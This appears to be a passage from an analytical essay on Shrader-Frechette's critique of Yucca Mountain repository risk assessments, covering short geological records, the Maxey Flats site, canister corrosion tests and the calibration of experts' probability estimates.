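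In its 1986 environmental assessment, the DOE wrote that the site would meet the EPA's standards if present conditions, as it then understood them, lasted for 10,000 years. Shrader-Frechette asked how anyone could guarantee that they would. No inductive argument guarantees its conclusion, so the fair question is how likely those conditions were to last, and what reason the DOE had for thinking they would. The DOE's conclusion depended heavily on their lasting, yet it admitted in the same assessment that changes in climate might alter the slope that drives the groundwater by an uncertain amount.

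In places she pressed the point too far. She attacked, for example, the DOE's statement that extreme weather was too rare and too mild to significantly affect "the safety of repository operation". Operation is the period of decades when workers are still putting waste underground, so a few decades of weather records are about the right length for it.

### Explaining and predicting

Hodges, the peer reviewer who complained that Congress had asked geology for predictions, thought that longer records would not solve the problem. A geologist can work out from layers of ash when a volcano erupted, and often why, without being able to say when it will erupt again. Those who do make forecasts rely on what Hodges called "a sort of inverse uniformitarianism". Uniformitarianism is the principle that the processes at work today also shaped the rocks of the past, which lets geologists use the present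 to explain the past. Forecasters instead use the past to predict the future. According to Shrader-Frechette, geologists have largely abandoned uniformitarianism as a basis for precise prediction since they accepted plate tectonics.

Hodges called earthquake prediction "a hit-or-miss proposition" and forecasts of tectonic activity "not much better than educated guesses". He thought it "patently absurd" to try to predict the probability of volcanic disruption over 10,000 years.

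Hodges's earthquake example proves less than it seems to. Predicting an earthquake means naming a time and a place, but a repository's designers only need to know roughly how often strong shaking occurs and how strong it can get. Similarly, a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But the insurer has records of many thousands of deaths, while geologists may have traces of only a few large movements on any one fault. That shortage of cases is a better reason for Hodges's doubts than the difference between explaining and predicting.

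Shrader-Frechette added that the regulations made matters worse by demanding very precise predictions. The regulations did set precise limits, such as a release of no more than one part in 100,000 a year, but a prediction doesn't have to be precise to show that a repository would meet them. If scientists could say only that the release would be between one part in ten million and one part in a million a year, their estimate would be uncertain by a factor of ten, but the repository would still comply. Precision matters when the estimate is close to the limit. Otherwise, the DOE needed an upper bound it could trust.

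### How long a quiet record would have to be

Suppose that some damaging event happens at random, at an average rate of r per year that never changes. The chance of seeing none in T years is then

chance of a clean record = e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians often rule out any rate so high that a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time, and say that they do so with 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so

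highest rate not ruled out ≈ 3 / T

If no event occurs in thirty years of records, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1 events a year. That rate would still allow about a thousand events in 10,000 years.

If events occur at a rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in 10,000 years is 1 − e^(−10,000r). That chance is 1 percent or less only if r is no more than about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that r is this low requires a record of about 3 million years with no events.

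| Length of clean record | Highest yearly rate not ruled out | Chance of an event in 10,000 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 304 days | 3.6 | Almost 100% |
| 30 years | 0.1 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 years | 3 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 years | 3 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 1 million years | 3 in 1 million | 3% |
| 3 million years | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 300 million years | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |

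The last two rows use the probabilities in the EPA's first proposed standard, one chance in 100 and one in 10,000. Reaching them requires clean records about 300 and 30,000 times as long as the forecast period. The final standard used one chance in 10 and one in 1,000, which would require records about 30 and 3,000 times as long.

These figures are upper bounds, so thirty years without an eruption do not make an eruption likely, and settling the question requires other evidence. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful for anything that depends on climate, and that the record is complete. If each event has only a probability d of leaving a trace that geologists would find, the bound becomes 3/(dT), so a record that contains traces of half of all events has to be twice as long to give the same bound.

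The rule is for events that have not happened, whereas rain falls every year. If the yearly total typically differs from the average by about half of that average, thirty years of data would give the average to within about 18 percent. That is a respectable measurement of the present climate, but no guide to rainfall in a different one.

Shrader-Frechette wrongly claimed that an event with an annual probability of one in a million, a figure some assessors had given for volcanic disruption, would be "virtually certain" during the repository's lifetime. Its chance over 10,000 years is about 1 percent. In her next sentence, she correctly converts the same figure to one in a thousand over 1,000 years, which she calls "quite high". The event would take about 3 million years to become even 95 percent likely. Some of the waste does stay radioactive that long, but the rules she was discussing stopped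 at 10,000 years. Still, the DOE could not ignore a 1 percent chance, since the EPA's final standard limited even releases with a chance as low as one in 1,000.

### Ten days at Maxey Flats

Shrader-Frechette used Maxey Flats, a hilltop in Kentucky, as an example of what can follow from a short study. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Maxey Flats, Kentucky, Disposal Site* (2022), the Nuclear Engineering Company buried low-level radioactive waste there from May 1963 to December 1977. A geologist had drilled test wells in 1962 and studied them for ten days. He found them dry and concluded that very little water could move through the rock.

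Ten days was too short, because in rock with few openings a new hole can take days or even weeks to fill. By October 1963 water stood in the test holes, 6 to 20 feet below the surface. Shrader-Frechette says that geologists who later observed the wells for a year concluded that water moved through the rock easily. Elsewhere in the article, she describes a later dispute in which industry and university geologists pointed out that the shale itself was nearly watertight, while geologists from federal agencies answered that water could travel through cracks in it. Both could be right about the same hill, because a well that misses the cracks stays dry even if water is flowing through them a few feet away.

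In her 1993 book, Shrader-Frechette quotes the company's officials as calling the possibility of migration off the site "essentially nonexistent". They told residents that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but by her account it was two miles off the site in less than ten years.

She put the error at six orders of magnitude, but by her own figures it is nearly nine. Two miles is about 250,000 times as far as half an inch, and 24,000 years is 2,400 times as long as ten, so the plutonium would have moved some 600 million times as fast as predicted. The ten-year figure is less certain. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Maxey Flats Radioactive Waste Site, Kentucky* dates the detection of plutonium off the site to about eleven years after it opened, though that hardly changes the ratio.

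The route matters more, because the prediction was about how fast plutonium moves through the ground. In *Hydrogeologic investigation of the Maxey Flats radioactive waste burial site*, a U.S. Geological Survey study, Zehner (1983) found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the deeper rock and in the sediment of the adjacent valley. Tritium was the only substance from the waste that he could identify there with certainty. Other substances from the waste had reached the streams, but he thought rainwater running over the surface might have carried them. Fowler and Polzer, in *A Review of Research Conducted by Los Alamos National Laboratory*, describe an earlier study that identified runoff as a major source of the radioactivity, including plutonium, in the site's drainage channels.

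If storms washed the plutonium off the surface, it did not pass through the shale, so the half inch and the two miles describe movement by different routes. The residents had still received a false assurance, because they wanted to know whether plutonium would leave the site by any route. But the mistake would then have been to treat the slowest route as the only one, and a longer test of the shale would not have corrected it.

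The prediction was also badly wrong underground. Fowler and Polzer report that some plutonium had migrated a short distance from a burial trench, although researchers found little of it in dissolved form more than three meters away. Even one meter in 20 years would be almost 100,000 times as fast as half an inch in 24,000 years. The waste contained chemicals, such as EDTA, that bind to metal atoms and keep them dissolved. Plutonium bound this way does not stick to soil as it otherwise would. The plutonium probably went no farther because soil microbes broke down much of the EDTA and dissolved iron competed for it.

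Fowler and Polzer concluded that years of work at Maxey Flats had not conclusively proved or disproved that radioactive material, including plutonium, was leaving the site underground, with tritium as a possible exception. One reason was that the eight wells drilled when the site opened had no cement seal, so surface water could leak in and spoil the samples. They thought scientists should have asked what would migrate, and how fast, before the burials began, and should have installed the equipment to find out. This supports Shrader-Frechette better than the story of the half inch does, because it shows that a long investigation can fail even at a shallow site if the early measurements are poor.

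Other agencies have been firmer about tritium and shallow groundwater. Land, Air & Water's *Maxey Flats* (2024) reports that monitoring by Kentucky's health department first showed signs of migrating tritium in 1972, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Maxey Flats, Kentucky, Disposal Site* (2025) states that monitoring since the early 1970s has confirmed that tritium moved through the shallow groundwater. The EPA later ordered a cleanup because releases might present an "imminent and substantial endangerment".

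Shrader-Frechette acknowledged that Maxey Flats has limits as evidence about Yucca Mountain. Maxey Flats gets about 44 inches of rain a year by Zehner's figures, which is more than seven times as much as Yucca Mountain gets. The trenches were unlined and at most 30 feet deep, and rain soaked in through their covers. Much of the waste arrived in steel drums, wooden boxes or cardboard. The plan for Yucca Mountain put the waste in metal containers 300 meters down, where the storms that washed the surface of the Kentucky site could not reach it. Fowler and Polzer recommended that future burial sites be in arid or semiarid regions, which is an argument for a place like Yucca Mountain.

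The two sites were more alike in how scientists studied them. At both, modelers assumed that water above the water table moves only downward, but at Maxey Flats, in Kentucky, some contamination moved sideways. At both, scientists had to judge how much cracks mattered from a limited number of holes, and they relied on rock or soil to catch plutonium. Maxey Flats is therefore little basis for predicting how fast Yucca Mountain would leak, but it is a good reason to distrust a short test of a single route.

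### The longer record in the rocks

Geologists at Yucca Mountain also had physical evidence that went back much further than instrument records. Faults cut through layers of known age, old shorelines mark vanished lakes, and minerals show where water once stood. The study of faults that the ESSE team relied on covered roughly two million years. If geologists could have detected every new fault in that time and found none, the rule of three would put the chance of one in the next 10,000 years at no more than about 1.5 percent. If the rocks preserved only half of such events, the bound would be 3 percent. Seismometer records alone could not support a bound nearly as low as either.

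Shrader-Frechette relied on the same kind of record. To show that Nevada's climate could change, she cited a study of its vegetation over the past 45,000 years and the lakes that filled parts of the Great Basin during the Wisconsin glaciation. She dated that glaciation to two million years ago, but it ended only about 12,000 years ago, so her evidence was better than she realized. She could use this record without contradicting herself because one ancient lake is enough to show that the region can be wet, whereas showing how wet it can get requires a record without important gaps.

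The water table shows how a bound can work. One researcher calculated that it might rise 130 meters if rainfall doubled, and a National Academy of Sciences panel put the greatest rise in that case at 400 feet, or about 120 meters. The plan placed the waste more than 600 feet, or 180 meters, above the water table. On those figures, rising groundwater would not reach the waste even if rainfall doubled, and nobody needed to predict when that would happen. Shrader-Frechette replied that the panel itself had warned of "large uncertainty" and of few data to constrain its models. The bound also doesn't cover water seeping down from above.

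In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write new standards for Yucca Mountain and to take advice from the National Academy of Sciences. A committee of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, published that advice in August 1995. The committee went further than the DOE had. It found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years and wanted compliance measured at the time of greatest risk, whenever that came. It held that the probabilities and consequences of climate change, earthquakes and eruptions at the site were "sufficiently boundable" for assessments covering about a million years. In its view, geologists could establish what had happened over millions of years by studying the rocks carefully, and could extrapolate from that to similar periods in the future.

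The committee did not have the same confidence in predictions about people. It thought nobody could scientifically predict far-future societies or estimate how often someone would break into the repository. Resources' *Using Science Soundly*, a first-hand account of the work on the standard, similarly concludes that science alone could settle few of the important regulatory questions and sometimes had nothing to contribute.

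Shrader-Frechette (1996), in *Science versus educated guessing*, praised the committee for its candor about human intrusion and for refusing to stop at 10,000 years. But she considered its confidence in million-year geological projections to be opinion presented as science. The ESSE's peer reviewers had stated that projections of tectonic and volcanic activity would involve large uncertainties "that cannot be quantified using standard statistical methods", and the committee had neither answered them nor listed their report in its bibliography. Her 1992 article attributes that statement to all 14 reviewers, but her 1996 article says that 9 of the 14 signed it.

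The two groups may not have disagreed as much as Shrader-Frechette (1997) thought, because an uncertainty that standard statistics cannot quantify may still have an upper limit. In *Academy Recommendations on the Proposed Yucca Mountain Waste Repository*, she allowed that the two positions might be consistent and complained mainly that the committee had not examined whether they were. She also wrote that only one of its fifteen members appeared to hold an advanced degree in geology or hydrogeology, and one other in hydrology. These are reasons to want a fuller argument from the committee, but they do not show that its conclusion was false.

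Her better objection is that if human activity can affect how the repository performs, nobody can predict its performance, because nobody can predict human activity. The committee left human intrusion out of its combined estimate of risk, so its million-year claim holds only if people leave the site alone. An assessment made on that assumption can be useful as a test of the mountain itself, but not as a forecast of what will happen.

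The arithmetic also supports her once the period grows to a million years. If the record shows no event in three million years, the chance of one in the next 10,000 years is at most about 1 percent. Over the next million years, the same record allows a chance as high as 63 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take a record of 300 million years without an event, many times the age of the mountain. A rock record just long enough to answer the DOE's question about 10,000 years is therefore too short, by itself, to answer the committee's question about a million. The committee could still be right, because it spoke of bounding consequences as well as probabilities. If an earthquake would release almost nothing, the number of earthquakes matters little. Similarly, an assessor who cannot date the next glacial period can assume that several will come and use the wetter climate in the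 calculations.

A 2009 letter in the American Physical Society's newsletter Physics & Society defended this practice, arguing that regulators make more conservative assumptions as they look further ahead and know less, so the predictions also become more cautious. This works for dangers that somebody has listed. An assessor can assume twice the rainfall or a faster leak, but has no conservative value to enter for a process nobody has thought of, such as plutonium traveling with EDTA.

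### What a known mechanism adds

Nobody doubts that plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, though it has never been observed for that long, and Shrader-Frechette's own case depends on such figures. A gram contains about 2.5 × 10^21 atoms, and more than two billion of them decay every second, so an hour in a laboratory provides trillions of events. Physicists also understand decay well enough to know that an atom's chance of decaying does not depend on its age, and that heat, water and pressure in a repository would not noticeably change that chance for plutonium. A short record can support a very long forecast when the sample is large and the mechanism stays the same.

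Most processes in the mountain fall short of this. The DOE stated that it expected no rock to dissolve in 10,000 years "or thereafter", which surprised Shrader-Frechette more than its claims about the weather. Yet the statement was among the better founded, and would remain true as long as the groundwater chemistry stayed the same. Adding "or thereafter" was careless, because nobody had shown that the chemistry would never change.

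Groundwater movement is a harder case. Hydrologists calculate it with Darcy's law, in which flow is proportional to the pressure gradient. The law describes flow through a material's fine pores, averaged over a volume. It has worked well for sand and similar material, but Shrader-Frechette pointed out that it is unsuitable for water running through separate fractures. A modeler who applies it to fractured tuff may therefore be relying on the wrong mechanism. How much water moved through the fractures became a central question in later studies of the mountain.

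The same difficulty affected tests of how well the rock catches radioactive particles. In some tests, researchers used crushed tuff, which has far more exposed surface for particles to stick to than solid rock. The waste would pass through cracks in solid rock, which catches less. Particles do stick to tuff, but more years of testing crushed samples would only have measured more accurately how well crushed tuff catches them. Results also varied by a factor of at least 10,000 between different kinds of tuff.

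The containers had to last for 300 to 1,000 years, but the longest canister tests that Shrader-Frechette cites ran for about three years. Whether such short tests can support a claim about corrosion over centuries depends on how the metal fails.

Some metals corrode evenly. Suppose, for illustration, that a container has walls 10 millimeters thick and that tests show a loss of a thousandth of a millimeter a year. At that rate it would lose one millimeter in 1,000 years. If the layer of corrosion protects the metal beneath, the loss will slow down, so it is cautious to assume a constant rate. Researchers can measure the early loss and use it to predict the later loss, provided that the temperature and the water stay within the range they tested. Because the wall is ten times as thick as the predicted 1,000-year loss, the measured rate could be several times too low without much harm over that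 period.

Stress-corrosion cracking occurs when a susceptible metal is under tension in a corrosive environment. Unlike uniform corrosion, it may leave the metal looking sound for a long time, then crack through the wall quickly. Very little metal may be lost by then, so a low rate of uniform corrosion does not show that a canister is safe from cracking. In one set of experiments that Shrader-Frechette cites, researchers exposed the stainless steel then planned for the canisters to groundwater and tuff at 200 degrees Celsius, about the highest temperature expected near the waste. Every canister cracked within a year.

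That result was stronger evidence than a test of the same length without failures would have been, because one year is long enough to show that a metal can fail. It did not show that every metal would fail. The DOE could choose another alloy or keep the containers cooler. Shrader-Frechette herself supposed that it would improve the canisters somehow, but it would be difficult to show that the improved ones would last.

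Suppose researchers tested 100 pieces of a new alloy for three years and none cracked. That would be 300 piece-years without a crack, so by the rule of three they could rule out only cracking rates above 1 percent a year. A container that cracked at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of failing within 300 years. To show that the chance of failure over those 300 years was no more than 1 percent, they would have to test about 30,000 pieces for three years without a crack. Even then they would be assuming that old metal is no more likely to crack than new metal, which a three-year test cannot establish.

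Researchers can speed up the test by raising the temperature or the stress. If they know how the rate of cracking depends on temperature, a year in hotter water can stand in for many years in the repository. But they have to show that the metal would fail in the same way at both temperatures. A reaction that dominates in a hot test may hardly matter in a cooler tunnel, and the test may end before a slower reaction that matters in the tunnel has had time to appear. To defend a 300-year life for such a container, the DOE would have needed evidence about what makes cracks start and whether those conditions would arise underground.

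## Were the experts' probabilities measurements or opinions?

Where the tests and the geological records fell short, the DOE's experts used their own judgment. According to Shrader-Frechette, the ESSE team wrote that subjective judgments had played a "significant" and even a "critical" role, because the data were inadequate and the team could not quantify many of the risks. The team also wrote that its evaluation gave "an unbiased and objective presentation" of the information on each guideline. She thought these two claims were inconsistent.

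Subjective judgments can be reported objectively, because "subjective" describes where a judgment comes from and "objective" here describes how someone reports it. A newspaper that prints ten bookmakers' odds is printing opinions, but it reports them objectively if it copies every figure correctly and leaves none out. By that standard, the ESSE team needed to show whose judgment was behind each finding and how much its members disagreed. But its results table gave a single phrase for each condition, such as "Condition is likely to be met", which reads like a fact about the mountain.

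The reviewer John Bell asked why a decision that rested on subjective data could not just as well have gone against the site. It could have if "subjective" meant arbitrary, but evidence can constrain judgment. A doctor uses judgment to read an X-ray, for example, but what is on the film limits what the doctor can reasonably conclude. Shrader-Frechette took Bell's question to show that calling the site suitable was not a purely objective decision. That is true, but a decision to call it unsuitable would also have been partly subjective.

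When reviewers pressed the DOE about uncertain geological data, it replied that the evidence could produce "considerable, if not complete, confidence in the minds of responsible investigators". Taken literally, this is a claim about the investigators. Their confidence is strong evidence about the mountain only if such people are usually right when they are confident.

### What the peer reviewers would sign

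The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) asked 14 outside experts whether the ESSE gave "an objective and technically defensible view" of the site's suitability. According to the DOE's record of the peer review, the resulting report consists mostly of their comments and the team's replies, on formal response forms. Each reviewer could also sign a statement that the ESSE was unbiased and objective. Shrader-Frechette read the statements and found that five reviewers had not simply agreed.

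| Reviewer | What the reviewer did, by Shrader-Frechette's account |
|---|---|
| Walter Arabasz | Signed a statement denying that the final version was unbiased and objective |
| T. Webb | Did not sign the statement that it was |
| Marco Einaudi, David Kreamer, W. G. Pariseau | Agreed, provided that the team revised the report as they had asked |

She concluded that more than a third of the panel thought at least the original draft was not unbiased and objective. That is a fair reading of everyone in the table except perhaps Webb. She also wrote that "several" reviewers thought the same of the final version, but her account names only one who said so. Webb may have had another reason for not signing, and counting a missing signature as a denial would be an appeal to ignorance. The other three had set a condition, and most of the panel signed a further statement that the revised report dealt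 adequately with their comments.

The reviewers' consensus statement damaged the DOE's case more than the missing signatures did. Shrader-Frechette quotes the reviewers as writing that many aspects of the site's suitability "are not well suited for quantitative risk assessment". These included tectonic and volcanic projections whose uncertainties they thought standard statistics could not quantify. The EPA's standard limited probabilities, so the reviewers were in effect telling the DOE that standard methods would not produce the probabilities it needed.

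Standard statistical methods estimate a probability by counting past events, and the reviewers were right that there were too few events to count. They did not deny that an expert could have a reasonable opinion about the chance of an eruption. The DOE could still ask for such opinions, but it would have to treat them differently from counts. In its own review of the ESSE, the NRC warned that the DOE's use of expert judgment generally did not follow the good practices in NRC documents, and that many analyses, including those of volcanic risk, were not cautious enough.

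### When an opinion can be a probability

Car accidents are so common that the yearly risk of dying in one is close to a measurement, and Shrader-Frechette considered such figures valuable and objective. Estimates for rarer events depend much more on who makes them. Reputable assessments of a planned liquefied natural gas terminal in Oxnard, California, differed by a factor of 1,000 on the yearly chance that someone would die in an accident there. Government estimates of the chance of another accident like the one at the Three Mile Island reactor differed by a factor of 100. The experts were assessing the same terminal and the same kind of reactor, so the differences came from their models and assumptions.

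Many statisticians would reply that a probability can be an opinion and still have value. On the Bayesian view, every probability is a degree of belief, and a long record of accidents matters because it leads reasonable people toward similar numbers. Without such a record, they may disagree, but each can still state a degree of belief, provided it is labeled as one and is coherent, and the person stating it is well calibrated.

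Coherence means that a person's probabilities fit together. Suppose an assessor gives a 60 percent chance that a canister will last 1,000 years and a 60 percent chance that it will not. The assessor should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the canister lasts that long, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so the assessor spends $1.20 to collect $1. Anyone can check for this kind of mistake without waiting to see how long the canister lasts. But coherence is a weak requirement, since a person can hold absurd beliefs that fit together perfectly.

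Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the stated claims prove true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Experts often state a range instead of a single number, and about nine in ten of their 90 percent ranges should contain the true value. They could meet that standard by making every range very wide, so the ranges also have to be narrow enough to help someone decide. Unlike checking coherence, checking calibration requires outcomes. Weather forecasters can learn from a new outcome every day, but experts on the next 10,000 years at Yucca Mountain won't see the outcomes in time to learn from them.

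Shrader-Frechette could accept most of this. In her 1993 book she argues that nobody can completely separate a risk from people's perception of it, because even an accident rate depends on choices about which cases to count and how to average them. If every estimate of risk involves judgment, her complaint must be the one she made in her 1992 article, that the experts were overconfident and often gave no limits of error.

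### Exact answers from false assumptions

A precise calculation can disguise an opinion if it answers a different question from the one people care about. Shrader-Frechette called this "specious accuracy", a term she took from the economist Oskar Morgenstern. She compared it to a drunk who looks for his watch under a street light because that is the only place he can see.

Some DOE assessors calculated how fast radioactive material would leave Yucca Mountain by assuming that only one radioactive substance was moving, that the fractures in the rock were uniform and parallel, or that water flowed in only one direction. They could not have done the calculation without such assumptions, but nobody believed the mountain was like that. Another group worked out which tests the project should run but excluded from its study the level of confidence the results had to reach.

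A margin of error may not reveal the problem, because it covers only the uncertainties that someone included. Project scientists put the uncertainty in their measurements of how fast spent fuel oxidizes at 15 to 20 percent. They also acknowledged an "underlying uncertainty" about the rate itself, and its size can't be inferred from that margin.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the nuclear industry, makes a similar objection to risk studies of nuclear power plants. It points out that these studies assume plants always comply with safety requirements, although in practice they do not. The calculated chance of an accident therefore applies to a plant that follows all the rules.

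Every model leaves something out, so simplifying is not a fault in itself. A false assumption does no harm if it hardly changes the answer, or if it makes the site look worse than it is. A modeler who ignores the rock's ability to catch radioactive particles will overestimate how much escapes, so if the result is still under the limit, the real release should be too. Ignoring fractures is more dangerous because it may lead the modeler to underestimate how much escapes. Shrader-Frechette tended to treat any assumption known to be false as a reason to reject the result. Her case would have been stronger if she had asked which way each assumption moved the answer.

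She also criticized a study of heat in the rock that ignored the movement and evaporation of water. Its assessors had made that simplification for the rock mass but warned that such effects would strongly influence conditions very near the canisters, so readers knew where the calculation could mislead them. She praised other assessors for noting that their conclusions were their best scientific judgment and might not apply to a particular site. Whether such a calculation is specious depends on whether the warning is still given with the number when someone uses it to judge the site.

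### Seven ranges that missed

Nobody could check the Yucca Mountain probabilities against outcomes, but people had checked similar ones for nuclear reactors. WASH-1400, the *Reactor Safety Study*, issued in October 1975, was the first full-scale study to work out the probabilities and consequences of reactor accidents, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Shrader-Frechette describes it as the most famous study of its kind and a basis for American reactor policy. The study relied heavily on expert opinion where data were lacking.

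Dutch researchers later compared some of the study's estimates with failure frequencies at working reactors, using data from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By Shrader-Frechette's account, they could test seven estimates, including the rates of accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water and of failures in several of the backup systems that supply more. For each, WASH-1400 gave a range that was supposed to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. All seven observed values fell outside their ranges.

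If the experts had been well calibrated, each range would have had a one in ten chance of missing, so on average fewer than one of the seven would have missed. If the errors were also independent of one another, the chance that all seven would miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million.

But the errors were probably not independent. The seven estimates came from one study, which presumably used much the same methods and sources throughout. A single rule that made ranges too narrow could have affected all seven. In the extreme case, where one mistake caused every miss, the chance of seven misses is the same as the chance of one, which is one in ten. If the seven estimates amounted to three independent ones, the chance is one in a thousand.

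Experts so overconfident that their 90 percent ranges contain the true value only half the time would miss all seven about once in 128 tries if the errors were independent. That makes the result roughly 78,000 times as likely for them as for well-calibrated experts. If one mistake caused all the misses, the result is only five times as likely for the overconfident experts. The evidence therefore favors overconfidence on either assumption, but its strength depends on how closely the errors were connected, and "one in ten million" overstates it.

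The observed values also had errors. Serious failures are rare, so an observed frequency may come from only a few cases and be off by a factor of two or three. Shrader-Frechette also does not say whether the observed values were above or below the experts' ranges. A value below its range would mean that the system failed less often than the experts had predicted. Values outside the ranges in either direction are evidence that the ranges were too narrow, but only values above them would show that the study had made reactors look safer than they were.

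WASH-1400 was the work of different experts from those who studied Yucca Mountain, so its record is only indirect evidence about the site. But reactor engineers had some failures to learn from, while geologists had never seen a repository fail, so there is little reason to expect that the geologists' ranges were better. Shrader-Frechette also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that trained scientists make many of the same mistakes with probabilities as other people. By her account, experts' confidence tends to grow as they gather information, whether or not they become more accurate, which is worrying because the Yucca Mountain project spent billions of dollars gathering information.

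### Ten experts on one volcano field

One assessor whom Shrader-Frechette quotes wrote that there were "no good probabilities of volcanism at Yucca Mountain" because there had been too few events. In the mid-1990s the DOE nevertheless sponsored a study to produce such a probability by expert elicitation, which means formally asking experts for their probabilities. Geomatrix Consultants' *The Yucca Mountain probabilistic volcanic hazard analysis project* calls it one of the first major studies of expert judgment that the DOE authorized for the site.

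The ten experts had to estimate how often a dike, a sheet of molten rock rising through a crack, would cut through the repository. *Assessing volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain using expert judgment* calls this the volcanic hazard, the chance that an eruption disrupts the repository. A later assessment would have to estimate the volcanic risk, the chance that radioactive material then escapes.

The simplest way to make the estimate appears in the methods chapter of the Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*. It assumes that eruptions occur at random times and are equally likely anywhere in a region. If N eruptions occurred in T years in a region of area A, and the repository has area a, then

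yearly frequency of a hit ≈ (N / T) × (a / A)

*Volcanic Hazard Assessment at the Proposed Yucca Mountain High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository* counts six small volcanoes that erupted within 20 kilometers of the mountain during the Quaternary, roughly the last two million years. A circle of that radius covers about 1,257 square kilometers. If we assume, for illustration, that the repository covers 5 square kilometers, the frequency of eruptions within its area is (6 / 2,000,000) × (5 / 1,257), or about one in 84 million a year.

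The formula is easy to use, but each number in it requires a decision. If all six volcanoes had erupted in the last million years, using only that period would double the frequency. If volcanoes tend to form in the valleys rather than under the ridge, the frequency at the repository is lower than the formula gives. A dike several kilometers long could reach the repository from a volcano outside it, which makes a hit more likely. Six volcanoes are too few to settle these questions, so the experts had to use judgment.

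The study gave that judgment more structure than the ESSE had. Coppersmith describes a procedure that starts with a comprehensive database, gives every participant a defined role, and brings the experts together several times to discuss the evidence. Interviewers then questioned each expert individually. The Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System published each expert's full probability distribution by name, with its mean and percentiles, so readers can see what each expert believed and how sure they were.

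Alexander McBirney ranked parts of the region by how often eruptions were likely to occur there, and described the ranking as "purely qualitative", according to the Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System. He thought that volcanic activity had long been declining and would decline further over the next 10,000 years. In *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, another expert agreed that the volume of erupted rock had fallen but suggested that eruptions may recently have become slightly more frequent. Both could be right, because eruptions can become smaller and more frequent at the same time. The number of eruptions probably matters more than their size, since even a small eruption is fed by a dike, which could cut through the repository.

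According to Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues, the study's distribution for the yearly frequency of a hit ran from one in ten billion to one in ten million, with a mean of 1.6 in 100 million. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* gives the mean as 1.7 in 100 million, or about one in 60 million, but this difference is trivial compared with the range, whose highest figure is 1,000 times its lowest.

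| Part of the distribution | Chance of a hit per year | Chance of a hit in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean | About 1 in 60 million | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Lowest | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Assessors generally left out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring during the period of interest, according to a rule of thumb that Shrader-Frechette quotes from a DOE document. The mean is above that threshold, so the DOE could not ignore eruptions, but much of the range is below it, so the kind of average matters. Suppose one expert estimates one in ten million a year and another estimates one in a billion. Their ordinary average is about one in 20 million, which is above the threshold, and it would stay close to half the higher estimate however low the other was. The midpoint in terms of ratios is one in 100 million, right at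 the threshold. Using the ordinary average was the more cautious choice.

Geologists have found no dikes in the rock where the repository would go, which is about 13 million years old. If they would have found any that were there, the rule of three excludes hit frequencies above 3 in 13 million, or about one in 4 million a year. That counts against some analysts' estimates, which go as high as one in a million a year, ten times the top of the study's range. It doesn't help anyone choose within that range, because all of it is below one in 4 million.

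The estimate also had to change as evidence came in. The panel had relied mainly on the past five million years and had allowed for at least a few volcanoes buried under sediment. In 1999 an aerial magnetic survey, which can detect buried volcanic rock, raised new questions about how many there were. *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, by Perry, Cogbill and colleagues, points out that such an assessment depends on knowing when and where past eruptions occurred, and describes ten years of work to keep this one current. In the simple formula, twice as many volcanoes over the same period would double the chance of a hit. That is a large change, though much smaller than the thousandfold range. Finding more volcanoes did not show that the experts had been careless in 1996, since a degree of belief is supposed to change with the evidence.

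### What a panel cannot supply

The NRC published guidance for such studies, NUREG-1563, in 1996. It listed conditions that could justify an elicitation, such as the DOE being unable to reasonably obtain the data, or more than one model fitting the data it had. It also described nine steps, including choosing the experts, training them to state probabilities, giving them feedback on their answers, and documenting how the analysts combined those answers. If the ESSE team had worked this way, readers could have seen how much of each finding was judgment and how much the experts disagreed.

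However, no procedure can give the experts more volcanoes to study. Ten experts who have read the same database are not ten independent sources, and if the database lacks an important eruption, averaging their answers will not correct the omission. Discussion can expose one expert's mistake, but it can also persuade the others to share it. The choice of experts matters too. National Academy of Sciences panelists had worried that relying only on the DOE's own experts would "mask the degree of real uncertainty" at the repository. Outsiders can judge the choice of experts if the names are published, but they still will not know what other experts would have said.

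The 1996 volcanic study did not satisfy Shrader-Frechette, the DOE's best-known critic. Her *Expert decisionmaking in risk analysis* (1999) still listed ten problematic judgments by scientists about Yucca Mountain, and argued that American law made the problems worse. She had a point about the law, which required probabilities whether or not anyone had good grounds for them. But the study had dealt with much of her earlier complaint that experts gave no limits of error, since its thousandfold range made the uncertainty plain.

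It is much harder to find out whether the range was wide enough. The chance that no dike would hit the repository during the 10,000-year regulatory period was 99.9 percent at the top of the range and 99.9999 percent at the bottom. Even an observer who waited the whole period and saw no hit would learn almost nothing about which figure was better.

Experts can at least be tested on questions whose answers can be checked. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed asking them about quantities in their own field that the analyst knows or soon will, then giving more weight to those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. For instance, volcanologists could estimate the ages of lava flows that a laboratory was about to date. If an expert's 90 percent ranges contained only half of those ages, there would be little reason to trust that expert's probabilities for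 the next 10,000 years. There would be more reason if the ranges contained nine in ten, though dating an old eruption is a different skill from forecasting a new one.

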